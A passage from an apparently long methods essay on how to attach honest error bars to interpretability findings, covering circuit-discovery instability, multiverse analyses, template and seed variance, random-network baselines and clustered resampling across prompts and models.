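Suppose there are only two steps, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step and then stays there. If the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second, the conductance is 2. If the two gradients are swapped, the conductance is 0, because the activation rose when it had no effect on the output. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 in both cases.

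Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while the EAP-IG score may not. Real transformers are more complicated than a sum of branches, so the proof does not guarantee a better ranking in practice.

They therefore tested both scores on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with the same three kinds of task. From a dataset of about 10,000 prompts, they drew four subsamples of 1,000, found a circuit using each, and computed the six pairwise Jaccard indices. The circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, and both sets reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

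Four subsamples are enough to compare two methods if the same difference appears across many tasks and models, but they are a poor basis for an error bar on any one circuit. The six indices are not independent, because each circuit appears in three of them. Four draws can also miss unusual results. If one sample in 20 led to a very different circuit, there would be an 81% chance that none of the four did. The overlap is between circuits found from 1,000 prompts each, so circuits found from all 10,000 would probably be more stable.

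### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues also looked at why a circuit that works well on average can have a terrible score on some prompts. Their measure, unfaithfulness, compares how much the output changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt in the circuit and in the full model:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|.

The researchers left out KL divergence, another common measure, because of numerical problems. A perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness of 0. On one prompt, the score reached about 20, even though they had found the circuit for that prompt alone.

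Much of this comes from dividing the gap between the circuit's output change and the full model's by the full model's change. If the full model's output changes by 0.60 and the circuit's by 0.40, the gap is 0.20 and the unfaithfulness is 0.33. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but the unfaithfulness is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's output barely changed, and that the gap tended to be smaller on those prompts.

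The division is only part of the explanation, because the ratio would stay the same if the gap shrank in proportion to the model's change. They argue that when the model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges account for a larger share of the response. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then misses a smaller share of it.

This affects the error bar as well as the average. Suppose 99 of 100 prompts have unfaithfulness scores close to 0.3 and one has a score of 20. That prompt adds about 0.2 to the mean. It is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap resamples and appears at least twice in another 26%, so the width of the interval depends mostly on how often the bootstrap draws it. Averaging the changes over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did with their logit differences, largely avoids this problem.

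### Prompts that share a template

The main objection to bootstrapping prompts is that researchers rarely have a random sample of the ways a task can appear. They often write a few templates and fill them with different words, and a bootstrap can only reuse the prompts they have. *ChaosProbe* (2026), for example, compared four language models, and those from the same family came out most alike in all 200 resamples of 80 prompts. The paper warns that this doesn't show the result would hold for prompts outside the set.

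The choice of templates matters because a model may not handle them all in the same way. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the verb task, written in many templates, and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in other tasks and in Pythia 160M. In one case, a circuit that should have pushed the model towards plural verbs pushed it towards singular verbs when applied to another prompt.

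They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since nobody can list all the templates. Other studies support the weaker claim that the template matters:

- Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at the name task with the two names in either order. One head in GPT-2 small played the same general role in both orders but responded to completely different input signals.
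- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another. The versions differed in details such as the number of people mentioned or whether the sentence was active or passive.

The effect of changing the prompts probably depends on what changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested several changes to prompts that ask a model to rate something. Circuits found from two halves of the same dataset shared 65–80% of their edges, which is roughly the most overlap one could expect after a change of wording. Rewording the instructions gave a similar overlap, but renaming the labels of the prompt's fields lowered it by 10 to 25 percentage points. Larger units, such as attention heads, tend to be more stable than single edges. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations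 Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the attention heads identified for a task were the same under two very different styles of prompt.

If results depend on the template, a thousand prompts from one template are weak evidence about the behaviour in general. Suppose a circuit's recovery has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts with the same template, and the template averages have a standard deviation of 8 points. With 1,000 prompts from one template, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. That is correct for a claim about this template, but the standard error is 8 points if the result is used to estimate the average over all templates. Spreading the 1,000 prompts over 15 templates would reduce it to about 2.2 points, but a bootstrap that treated all the prompts as independent would give only 0.7.

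The remedy is to treat the templates as sampling units too. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) does this for the name task. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Dahiya and Blondin suspected that certain attention heads were partly responsible, so they replaced the output of these heads with an average taken from other prompts. To get an interval for the effect, they resampled the templates first and then the prompts within each chosen template. The logit difference improved by between 0.18 and 0.80 in the four models they tested, and all four intervals were above zero. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on an unrelated third name, the effect was positive in all four models, but only two intervals excluded zero.

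These intervals rest on only three or four groups of templates, so they are rough. With three templates, the first stage of the bootstrap has only ten possible outcomes, and one draw in nine picks the same template three times. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also report intervals that don't redraw the templates. More templates would help, but researchers write their own templates rather than drawing them at random from all the ways people might phrase the task. Even a bootstrap over many templates only covers phrasings similar to those the researchers thought of.

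## The case for varying the analysis choices

Even a perfect sample of prompts would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the researcher's analysis choices. Two researchers could make different but defensible choices and, with enough prompts, each would get a narrow interval around a different number. Both intervals might describe the sampling error correctly, but neither would cover the full range of plausible answers.

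A single analysis choice can change a result far more than sampling error does. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a copying circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved, which is the more common practice, than when they kept only the edges the algorithm had selected.

This problem is well known in other fields. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson write in *Specification curve analysis* that analytic decisions involve "variability not reflected by standard errors". *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a project in which 164 finance teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data. The differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. If the two were equal and independent, an error bar covering both would be about 1.4 times as wide as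 the usual one.

The standard remedy is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible combinations of choices and look at all the results. We call each complete combination a pipeline.

### How often the claim changes

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this idea to circuit discovery, using GPT-2 small and the name task from Wang and colleagues. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file documentation on how their systems work. A circuit is useful evidence in that documentation only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and tools, would file a compatible one.

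Mahale took all the options from published implementations:

- seven formulas for scoring edges
- 22 ways of replacing the activations outside the circuit (seven methods, five of which could use any of four kinds of corrupted prompt)
- four metrics for judging the circuit, with three thresholds each
- two versions of the prompts, and five seeds that selected which prompts to use

This gives 18,480 pipelines. One of the scoring formulas crashed every time, which left 15,840. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold. The circuits had very little in common, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04 between pairs.

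Different edges can still support the same conclusion, so Mahale compared claims instead of edges. A fixed piece of code classified each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and by whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. This allowed nine different claims, and two pipelines "flip" if their claims differ. If n_c of the N pipelines give claim c, the flip rate is

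F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The flip rate is the probability that two different pipelines, drawn at random from the set, lead to different claims. If seven of ten pipelines point to the early layers and three to the late layers, the flip rate is 47%.

Before the main run, Mahale registered a threshold of 20% for the flip rate, which the lower end of the confidence interval also had to exceed. The flip rate was 73.2% (95% CI 72.5–73.8%). The most common claim, from 41% of the pipelines, was that the model uses a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it uses a sparse circuit in the late layers. These two claims contradict each other about which layers contain the circuit.

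Standardising one choice left the flip rate high. It was still 59.4% when every pipeline used the same metric, and 70.1% when they used the same ablation method. Fixing the seed, and so the sample of prompts, lowered it only to 73.1%. New prompts could matter more than this suggests, because pipelines with the same seed usually differ in several other ways and would often disagree anyway. A fairer test would compare pipelines that differ only in their prompts.

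Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and was also part of the claim. Mahale therefore removed size from the claim, leaving only the dominant layer band, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The layer band still flipped on 27.1% of pairs (95% CI 25.5–28.6%). This also exceeds the 20% threshold, although Mahale had registered that threshold for the unrestricted flip rate.

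The 27% is an average over very different cases. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, and they account for about 40% of the same-size pairs. Among the remaining pairs, about 45% flipped. But 87% of those were pairs of circuits with only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, roughly the rate from guessing between the two names. Circuits that can't do the task may well lead to different claims about where the model does it.

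The circuits with 20 to 2,000 edges are therefore better evidence, and between 34% and 58% of their pairs flipped, depending on the size. (These rates count the size class as part of the claim, which makes little difference once the number of edges is fixed.) The instability seems real, but the study covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller replication on Pythia 160M but has not yet run it.

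### Why random circuits looked more stable

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes from all the edges in the model. Overall, the random circuits flipped less often (67.7%) than the circuits found by discovery methods (73.2%), which might suggest that circuit discovery is worse than picking edges at random.

The comparison is misleading because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the model, so it always leads to the same claim. A random circuit with 1,000 edges therefore automatically agrees with one that has 10,000. The discovery methods were more selective, and their circuits could still differ in where they were concentrated at 1,000 or 2,000 edges.

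The table separates pairs of the same size from the rest. The middle row follows by arithmetic from the other two.

| Pairs of circuits | Share of all pairs | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 27% | 42% |
| Different sizes | 79% | 85% | 74% |
| All pairs | 100% | 73% | 68% |

When the sizes are equal, the discovered circuits are clearly more stable than the random ones. The pooled result showed the opposite because almost four fifths of the pairs compared circuits of different sizes. Circuit discovery detects something about the model, and Mahale objects only that it isn't stable enough for a legal filing.

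### Edges that survive different settings

A flip rate measures disagreement between whole pipelines, but some parts of a circuit may be common to most of them. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) proposes a way to find these parts.

The method starts from an attribution graph, which shows how learned features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. CIRCUS prunes the same graph with B different pairs of thresholds and computes how often each edge e survives:

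s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B.

Parekh calls an edge "core" if it survives every setting, "contingent" if it survives at least half of them but not all, and "noise" if it survives fewer than half.

The settings should not just get progressively stricter, because then the edges that survive all of them (the core) are the same edges that survive the strictest. Parekh tried three settings of this kind on 70 prompts, and the core matched a single setting's circuit on every prompt. Parekh then used nine settings that combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. With these, the core matched a single setting's circuit on only 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and on none of 20 for Llama 3.2 1B.

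The circuits from these nine settings had an average Jaccard index of only about a third, yet the core kept 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma's graphs and 89% in Llama's. To check whether the core mattered causally, Parekh patched its nodes with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Patching every node that appeared in any of the circuits moved it by 34.2.

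But a high survival score doesn't guarantee that an edge is important. In another test, the rank correlation between an edge's score and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. The labels also depend on which settings the researcher includes. An edge that survives five of nine settings is labeled contingent. If the researcher adds two stricter settings and the edge fails both, its score drops to 5/11 and its label changes to noise, even though the model hasn't changed. Parekh therefore describes the score as a frequency within the chosen family of settings, without the formal guarantees of the statistical method that inspired it.

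That family is also narrow. It covers pruning thresholds but not the choice of scoring formula, which helped to produce almost disjoint circuits in the experiments of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard. The models had only one to two billion parameters, and the prompts were short and factual, such as simple arithmetic and questions about capitals. A core for a complex behaviour in a larger model could be much smaller or leave out most of what matters.

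### Stable findings in a random network

Different pipelines can also produce the same finding when it does not reflect anything the model learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. Their analysis was standard at the time but did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

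Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They gave the language model BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. A simple probe could then classify the sentences as positive or negative more accurately than chance.

A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to separate sentences containing "awful" from those containing "wonderful". With enough sentences, its accuracy would have a narrow confidence interval entirely above 50%. The result could also persist across new prompts, new probe seeds and many changes to the analysis. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

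The right comparison is therefore with random networks and not only with guessing. The researcher gives the network new random weights B times and repeats the whole analysis on each version. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks in each test, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network had to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A test at the 1% level would need at least 99 random networks.

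Every layer of the trained BERT classified sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, the middle layers did differ significantly. The negative result for sentiment is not conclusive, because a single random network out of 20 that scores well by chance is enough to prevent significance, and the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

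Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything. In an experiment on whether Pythia 160M represents the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks, to test whether the trained blocks add anything to what the embeddings contain. Mahale's random circuits keep the trained network unchanged and test only the selection of edges.

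Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very weak test, because a finding that passes may still be one of several explanations that fit the trained network equally well. The analysis settings may then determine which explanation the researcher finds.

### Is a flip rate a probability?

Mahale's 27% is only the chance that two same-size circuits will disagree if drawn at random from the results. But researchers don't choose analyses at random. They use the default settings of popular software or copy earlier papers, and some options are better than others.

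The flip rate also depends on how many versions of each option are in the set. Suppose one ablation method always points to the early layers and another to the late layers. If half of a large set of pipelines use each method, the flip rate is 50%. If the researcher adds variants of the first method until it makes up 90% of the set, the rate falls to 18%, which would pass Mahale's threshold. A similar imbalance arose by accident in the actual study. Pipelines that used comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, almost always produced a circuit, so they made up 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%.

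Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, call this danger the "illusion of probability". Readers tend to assume that the result most pipelines give is the most likely to be right. But the pipelines may not be equally credible, and many of them share steps, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

A confidence interval for the flip rate doesn't solve this. Mahale computed the interval by resampling pipelines as if they were sampling units, and states that it describes uncertainty only within the chosen grid. The interval's coverage is unknown for analyses other researchers might run.

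One reply is to ignore the frequencies and count any result from a justified pipeline as a possible answer, however rare it is. Rohrer and colleagues call this a possibilistic reading. A single defensible analysis that points to the late layers is then enough to cast doubt on an unqualified claim about the early ones. This avoids inventing a population of pipelines, but it also lets a single bad pipeline cast doubt on a claim. The 10-edge circuits in Mahale's study show why researchers have to screen out inadequate analyses first.

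Another reply is to sample the analysts. Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI coding agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses, and let them work independently. The agents disagreed, mostly over a few identifiable choices. For a hypothesis about trading volume, whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance between agents. The agents were real draws from a population, so the spread between their results has a clear statistical meaning.

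The agents may sample the wrong population of analyses, though, because they considered a narrower range of methods than human teams do, and different model families preferred different methods. Agreement among the agents was also sometimes misleading. When they saw the five highest-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, which Gao and Xiao attribute largely to imitation.

They therefore recommend listing the choices instead of sampling them. One agent lists the options for a published analysis, and another checks whether each is valid before anyone has seen an estimate, so nobody can drop a pipeline because of its result. The final measure is the share of valid pipelines that preserve the published conclusion, which is not the probability that the conclusion is true.

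### Pipelines that answer different questions

Pipelines can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, two of Mahale's metrics are sufficiency, which measures whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether the model loses the behaviour without the circuit. If the model has two parallel routes to the behaviour, one route can be sufficient even though removing it does little harm, so the two metrics should disagree about that route.

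The same can be true of choices that look purely technical. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats every such score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. In one example, each internal variable in a set has probability p of being replaced. With ten variables, an average of one is replaced at p = 0.1 and five at p = 0.5. An explanation could be accurate at p = 0.1 and fail at p = 0.5, and both results would be correct.

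*A traveler's guide to the multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) distinguishes choices between equivalent options, choices between options that differ in principle, and choices where the researcher can't tell which is the case. Mixing these can exaggerate the uncertainty. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a project in which many teams had studied the same data and reached different results. Much of the variation disappeared when the reanalysis included only answers to plausibly the same question.

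Even when pipelines address the same question, their results may differ only in details. Bayat Makou and colleagues moved their pruning threshold one step up and down, which changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two to three. But the choice of threshold hardly mattered for a claim about what the circuits compute, since the measure of how well circuits from one condition worked in another changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

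Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the circuits in the study got the same prompts right. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable. This is convincing for circuits of moderate accuracy but less so for the most accurate ones. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated errors, have a kappa of zero but still agree on 90.5% of prompts. Whether they count as the same mechanism depends on whether the claim is about their usual behaviour or the exceptions.

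A conflicting analysis can still count against a claim even if it answers a slightly different question. Rohrer and colleagues point out that research questions are often vague enough for researchers to switch between precise versions without noticing. If a paper claims that "the circuit for this task is in the early layers" without specifying a metric or an ablation method, a reasonable analysis that puts the circuit in the late layers is evidence against that claim. The researcher can respond by narrowing the claim to a particular metric and ablation method, and an analysis that used different ones then no longer contradicts it.

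## Which error bar fits which claim

Narrowing a claim can change which error bar it needs. A claim that a circuit recovers 87% of a behaviour in GPT-2 small needs an error bar over prompts, while a claim about small language models in general needs one that also covers training runs. Researchers who insist on new training runs and those who insist on new prompts can both be right, because they usually have different populations in mind.

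In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an artifact, which is one trained model with its particular weights, and the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and the method for setting the initial weights. They trained the language model BERT 25 times so that others could make claims about the procedure. The table adds a narrower and a broader kind of claim.

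| Claim | What the researcher has to redraw |
|---|---|
| This model on these prompts | Nothing, if the run is deterministic |
| This model on prompts like these | Prompts, or whole templates if the prompts share them |
| Models trained this way | Training runs, and also prompts unless the claim covers only the tested ones |
| Language models in general | Models from different developers, and also prompts |

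If a researcher patches one head on 100 listed prompts and reports the average effect, that average describes only those prompts and has no sampling error. For any claim about SAE features, variation across the SAE's training runs is also a source of uncertainty.

Analysis choices have no separate row, because any of the four claims could hold under one ablation method or under all reasonable ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random draws, whose effect shrinks as researchers average over more of them. It treats the scoring method as a fixed choice, and recommends either averaging over several methods or reporting the estimate along with how much it depends on the method.

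Some disagreement remains, because a paper can test a narrow claim and then discuss a broad one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this mismatch in a checklist of common mistakes, and argues that a paper with a narrower but clearly bounded claim contributes more. The same experiment can also support one broad claim and undermine another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks how Pythia 14M learns to use context to interpret ambiguous words. As with Trott's 1-back heads, development was similar across training runs, but the layer with the most important attention heads varied.

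### When one case is enough

One network is enough to show that something is possible. The BERT model with random weights in the previous section, for example, showed that a probe can beat chance on an untrained network. One counterexample is also enough to refute a claim about all models.

A single example can still be a false positive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and if a researcher tests each for some property with a 5% false-positive rate, about seven will pass even if none has it. The researcher should therefore retest the chosen head on prompts not used in the search.

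Showing that a mechanism exists gives little evidence of how common it is. If a researcher finds a mechanism in the only training run they examine, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of runs that have it is 5%. Finding it in all ten PolyPythias runs of one model size would raise the limit to 74%.

### Adding up the sources of variation

For a claim about new training runs and new prompts together, the error bar has to include both sources. Suppose a researcher trains a model from S seeds and tests every run on the same N prompts. The score of run s on prompt i is then

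x_si = μ + a_s + b_i + c_si.

Here μ is the average over all possible runs and prompts, a_s is how much better run s does than the average run, and b_i is how much easier prompt i is than the average prompt. The interaction c_si is whatever remains, such as one run doing unusually well on a prompt that the others find hard. If these parts are independent, their variances add, and averaging divides each variance by the number of separate draws behind it:

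Var(mean) = σ_seed²/S + σ_item²/N + σ_int²/(SN).

The same rule works for more than two sources. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies it to a design that crosses people with models, prompt templates, answer formats and two views of the data. That design has only one score per combination, so the last term also contains any leftover measurement noise.

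Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points between seeds, 40 between prompts and 20 for the interaction, and the researcher tests three runs on 400 prompts. The variance of the mean is

2²/3 + 40²/400 + 20²/1,200 = 1.33 + 4.00 + 0.33 = 5.67,

so the standard error is about 2.4 points.

Many papers would instead compute the error bar from the three run averages alone. All three runs use the same 400 prompts, so an unusually easy set raises all three averages equally and does not change the differences between them. The averages would have a standard deviation of about √(2² + 20²/400) = 2.2 points, which gives a standard error of 2.2/√3 = 1.3. This is the right figure for a claim about new training runs on these same 400 prompts. For a claim that also covers other prompts, it leaves out about 70% of the variance.

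More seeds don't solve this. Even with unlimited training runs, the prompt term stays at 4.00, so the full standard error can't fall below 2.0 points. The researcher would do better to use more prompts, or different prompts for each run:

| Design | Full standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 runs, the same 400 prompts | 2.4 |
| 12 runs, the same 400 prompts | 2.1 |
| 3 runs, the same 1,600 prompts | 1.6 |
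| 3 runs, 400 new prompts for each | 1.7 |

The last design needs no more computation than the first. It also makes the simple calculation from the run averages valid, because each repetition redraws both the training run and the prompts. With only three averages, the interval still needs a much larger multiplier than 1.96. But the runs become harder to compare with each other, since some will get easier prompts.

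Resampling only the prompts would give a standard error of about 2.1 in the original design, close to the full 2.4, but only because results vary so little between seeds in this example. If the standard deviation between seeds were 10 points instead of 2, the full standard error would be 6.1, but resampling only the prompts would still give 2.1.

Researchers don't need to know the three variances in advance. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap resamples the training runs and the prompts separately, with replacement, and in each round averages the scores of the chosen runs on the chosen prompts. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a paper on multilingual evaluation, also combines seed reruns with resampled test items, partly to find out whether the two contribute equally.

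When two methods are tested on the same runs and prompts, as in the USteer comparison, the appropriate error bar is on the difference between their scores. The formula applies to that difference too.

### When models react differently to the same wording

The interaction was the smallest term in the example, but it can be the most important one. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes used to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. To build such a probe, researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, then on prompts that look like ordinary use, and take the difference as a direction. The score is how well this direction separates other test prompts from real user requests. Researchers have compared these scores across models to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

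The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text in each. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the scoring items. A wording that gave a rising trend on one half usually gave one on the other. The trend was therefore a stable result of the wording. A researcher who used a single pair would have had no warning that another pair would reverse it.

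Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël summarised the consequences with a generalizability coefficient,

Eρ² = σ_model²/(σ_model² + σ_error²),

where σ_error² covers only the variation that can change how the models compare. The coefficient is 1 if the observed differences between models are all real, and 0 if none are. With a single pair of wordings, it was 0.018. Unlimited scoring items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. More items wouldn't help much because the models disagreed mainly about wordings, and every item in the usual design shares the same wording.

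These figures come from four related models and wordings Noël wrote, so other models or wordings could give quite different shares. Still, two published studies reported opposite trends with size, and both results fell within the range Noël found.

Noël also varied details that published descriptions of the method don't specify, such as which layers to include and whether to shorten long prompts. Across 12 versions that fit those descriptions, these details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

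### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two recent evaluation studies draw opposite conclusions about which source of variation matters most. They measure accuracy rather than internal mechanisms, but some interpretability experiments have very similar designs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They had compared training recipes using one run each, and later repeated one recipe with three seeds on a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to see how much the score varied with the seed alone. The seed determined the initial values of the small set of weights they trained and the order of the training examples. The data, settings, test questions and greedy decoding stayed the same.

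The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. This spread was larger than the difference between any two recipes the paper had compared using single runs. The paper puts the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points and concludes that training variance is roughly twice as large.

The "twice" is imprecise because it seems to compare the full range of 7.7 points with half the width of an interval. If the ±3.4 is a 95% interval, its standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. That standard deviation is itself very uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give it a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the runs were almost identical, but the third left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared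 with 10% and 3% in the others. The experiment shows that a run can go wrong in this way, but not how often.

In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 finished models on images and videos, mostly from fixed cameras. They reran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three seeds and greedy decoding (temperature 0). The standard deviation across seeds was below half a point on each of the five tasks they checked. Resampling the test items 10,000 times gave much wider intervals. They conclude that item sampling is the main source of uncertainty and that the spread across seeds is not a confidence interval on the score.

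| | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Bhat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the seed could change | Initial weights and order of training examples | Random choices while running a finished model |
| Standard deviation across three seeds | 4.4 points | 0.1 to 0.4 points |
| Uncertainty from the choice of test items | ±3.4 points | ±2.3 to ±7.6 points |

The two studies broadly agree about the uncertainty from test items. They differ about seeds because only Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained anything. Bhat and colleagues used greedy decoding, which left almost no randomness for their seeds to control. Their results still differed slightly between seeds, possibly because of rounding.

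Both conclusions fit the claims the researchers wanted to make. Kirouane and Petrocheilos were comparing training recipes, so they needed to know what each recipe would produce if they used it again. The one accuracy difference they still defend comes from 15 separately trained models. The six trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6%, and the nine that went through a second phase of training averaged 66.7%. The two groups used different mixtures of data versions, which weakens even this comparison. Bhat and colleagues were comparing particular finished models, so they didn't need to account for other training runs. Their intervals would be too narrow to show that one training method is better than another, and as they point out, the intervals also don't cover other prompts or decoding settings.

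Researchers who measure a circuit in a released model are in the same position as Bhat and colleagues. Those who compare two ways of training SAEs, or study how fine-tuning affects a model's internal features, are in the same position as Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

Training variance can be smaller than the uncertainty from test items, even when researchers retrain the whole model. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. They report that the standard deviation across seeds was generally well below the 95% interval for test items. On 1,165 science questions, for example, the standard deviation was 0.80 points and the interval was ±2.74 points.

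This comparison understates the importance of the seeds because it sets a standard deviation against a 95% interval. Dividing the ±2.74 by 1.96 gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the science questions, which is still larger than the seed standard deviation of 0.80. But on five of the 14 tests, the seed standard deviation is larger than the standard error. All five have more than 3,000 questions, which is consistent with the formula, since a longer test shrinks the item term but not the seed term. One of the five is weak evidence because the models were barely better than guessing on it.

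### Results that share a prompt or a model

The formula divides each variance by the number of independent draws, which is often smaller than the number of rows in the dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives both numbers for its measurements, one of which has 670 rows but only 52 clusters of prompts. Answers to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty, so 13 answers to one prompt contain less information than one answer to each of 13 prompts.

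If each cluster has m rows with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the usual formula gives. With 13 rows per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 4.6, so the interval should be about 2.1 times as wide. The simplest remedy is to resample whole clusters. Bhat and colleagues did this for object tracking, resampling 200 tracked objects instead of single video frames.

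The same problem arises when the unit is a pair of models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) tested whether an interpretability tool from one model works in another. One tool was a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse even harmless requests when added to its activations. The researchers ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and used the map to transfer the direction. They then measured the transferred direction's effect as a fraction of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction.

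Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs. The refusal experiment used only 100 because one model rarely refused even harmful requests and so could not serve as a target. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, the refusal directions carried between models reproduced an average of 54% of the effect. A carried direction that scores answers to multiple-choice questions reproduced only 16% of the accuracy gain on a set of science questions.

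The 100 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in many of them. Average recovery depended strongly on the target, ranging from 12% for one to 81% for another. If a target is difficult, all ten of its pairs have low scores, and a researcher learns little about other targets by testing it with more sources.

Suppose the target alone determined the result, and the ten targets had a standard deviation of 25 points. Treating the 100 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 25/√100 = 2.5 points, but there are only ten separate values, so the correct standard error is 25/√10 ≈ 7.9 points.

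Armstrong and colleagues therefore resampled the models. In each bootstrap round, they drew models with replacement and weighted each pair by how often its two models came up. The table compares these intervals with intervals from resampling pairs, and with the range of the averages across five seeds. For each seed, they redrew the prompts used to find the direction and fit the map, but kept the same models and evaluation prompts.

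| Result | Range over five seeds | 95% interval, resampling pairs | 95% interval, resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 54% | 53 to 55 | 47 to 59 | 37 to 70 |
| Science questions, 16% | 4 to 22 | 2 to 30 | −23 to 46 |

Resampling models gave intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs. For the science questions, the interval from resampling pairs lies entirely above zero, which suggests that the tool carries over at least a little. But the interval from resampling models includes zero, so the data don't show that the tool would help in a new set of models.

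The seeds are even less informative about new models. An error bar from the refusal averages would suggest that the 54% is accurate to within about a point, which is true only for these 11 models. The much wider interval from 37% to 70% better indicates what another researcher would find with similar models.

Even that interval may be too narrow for a claim about language models in general. Nine of the 11 models come from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), and models in a family often share training data and design choices. On the science questions, the tool reproduced 45% of the gain when carried between models of the same family, but only 11% when carried between families. If families differ in this way, they are the units to resample, and this study has only five.

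## What three or five seeds can show

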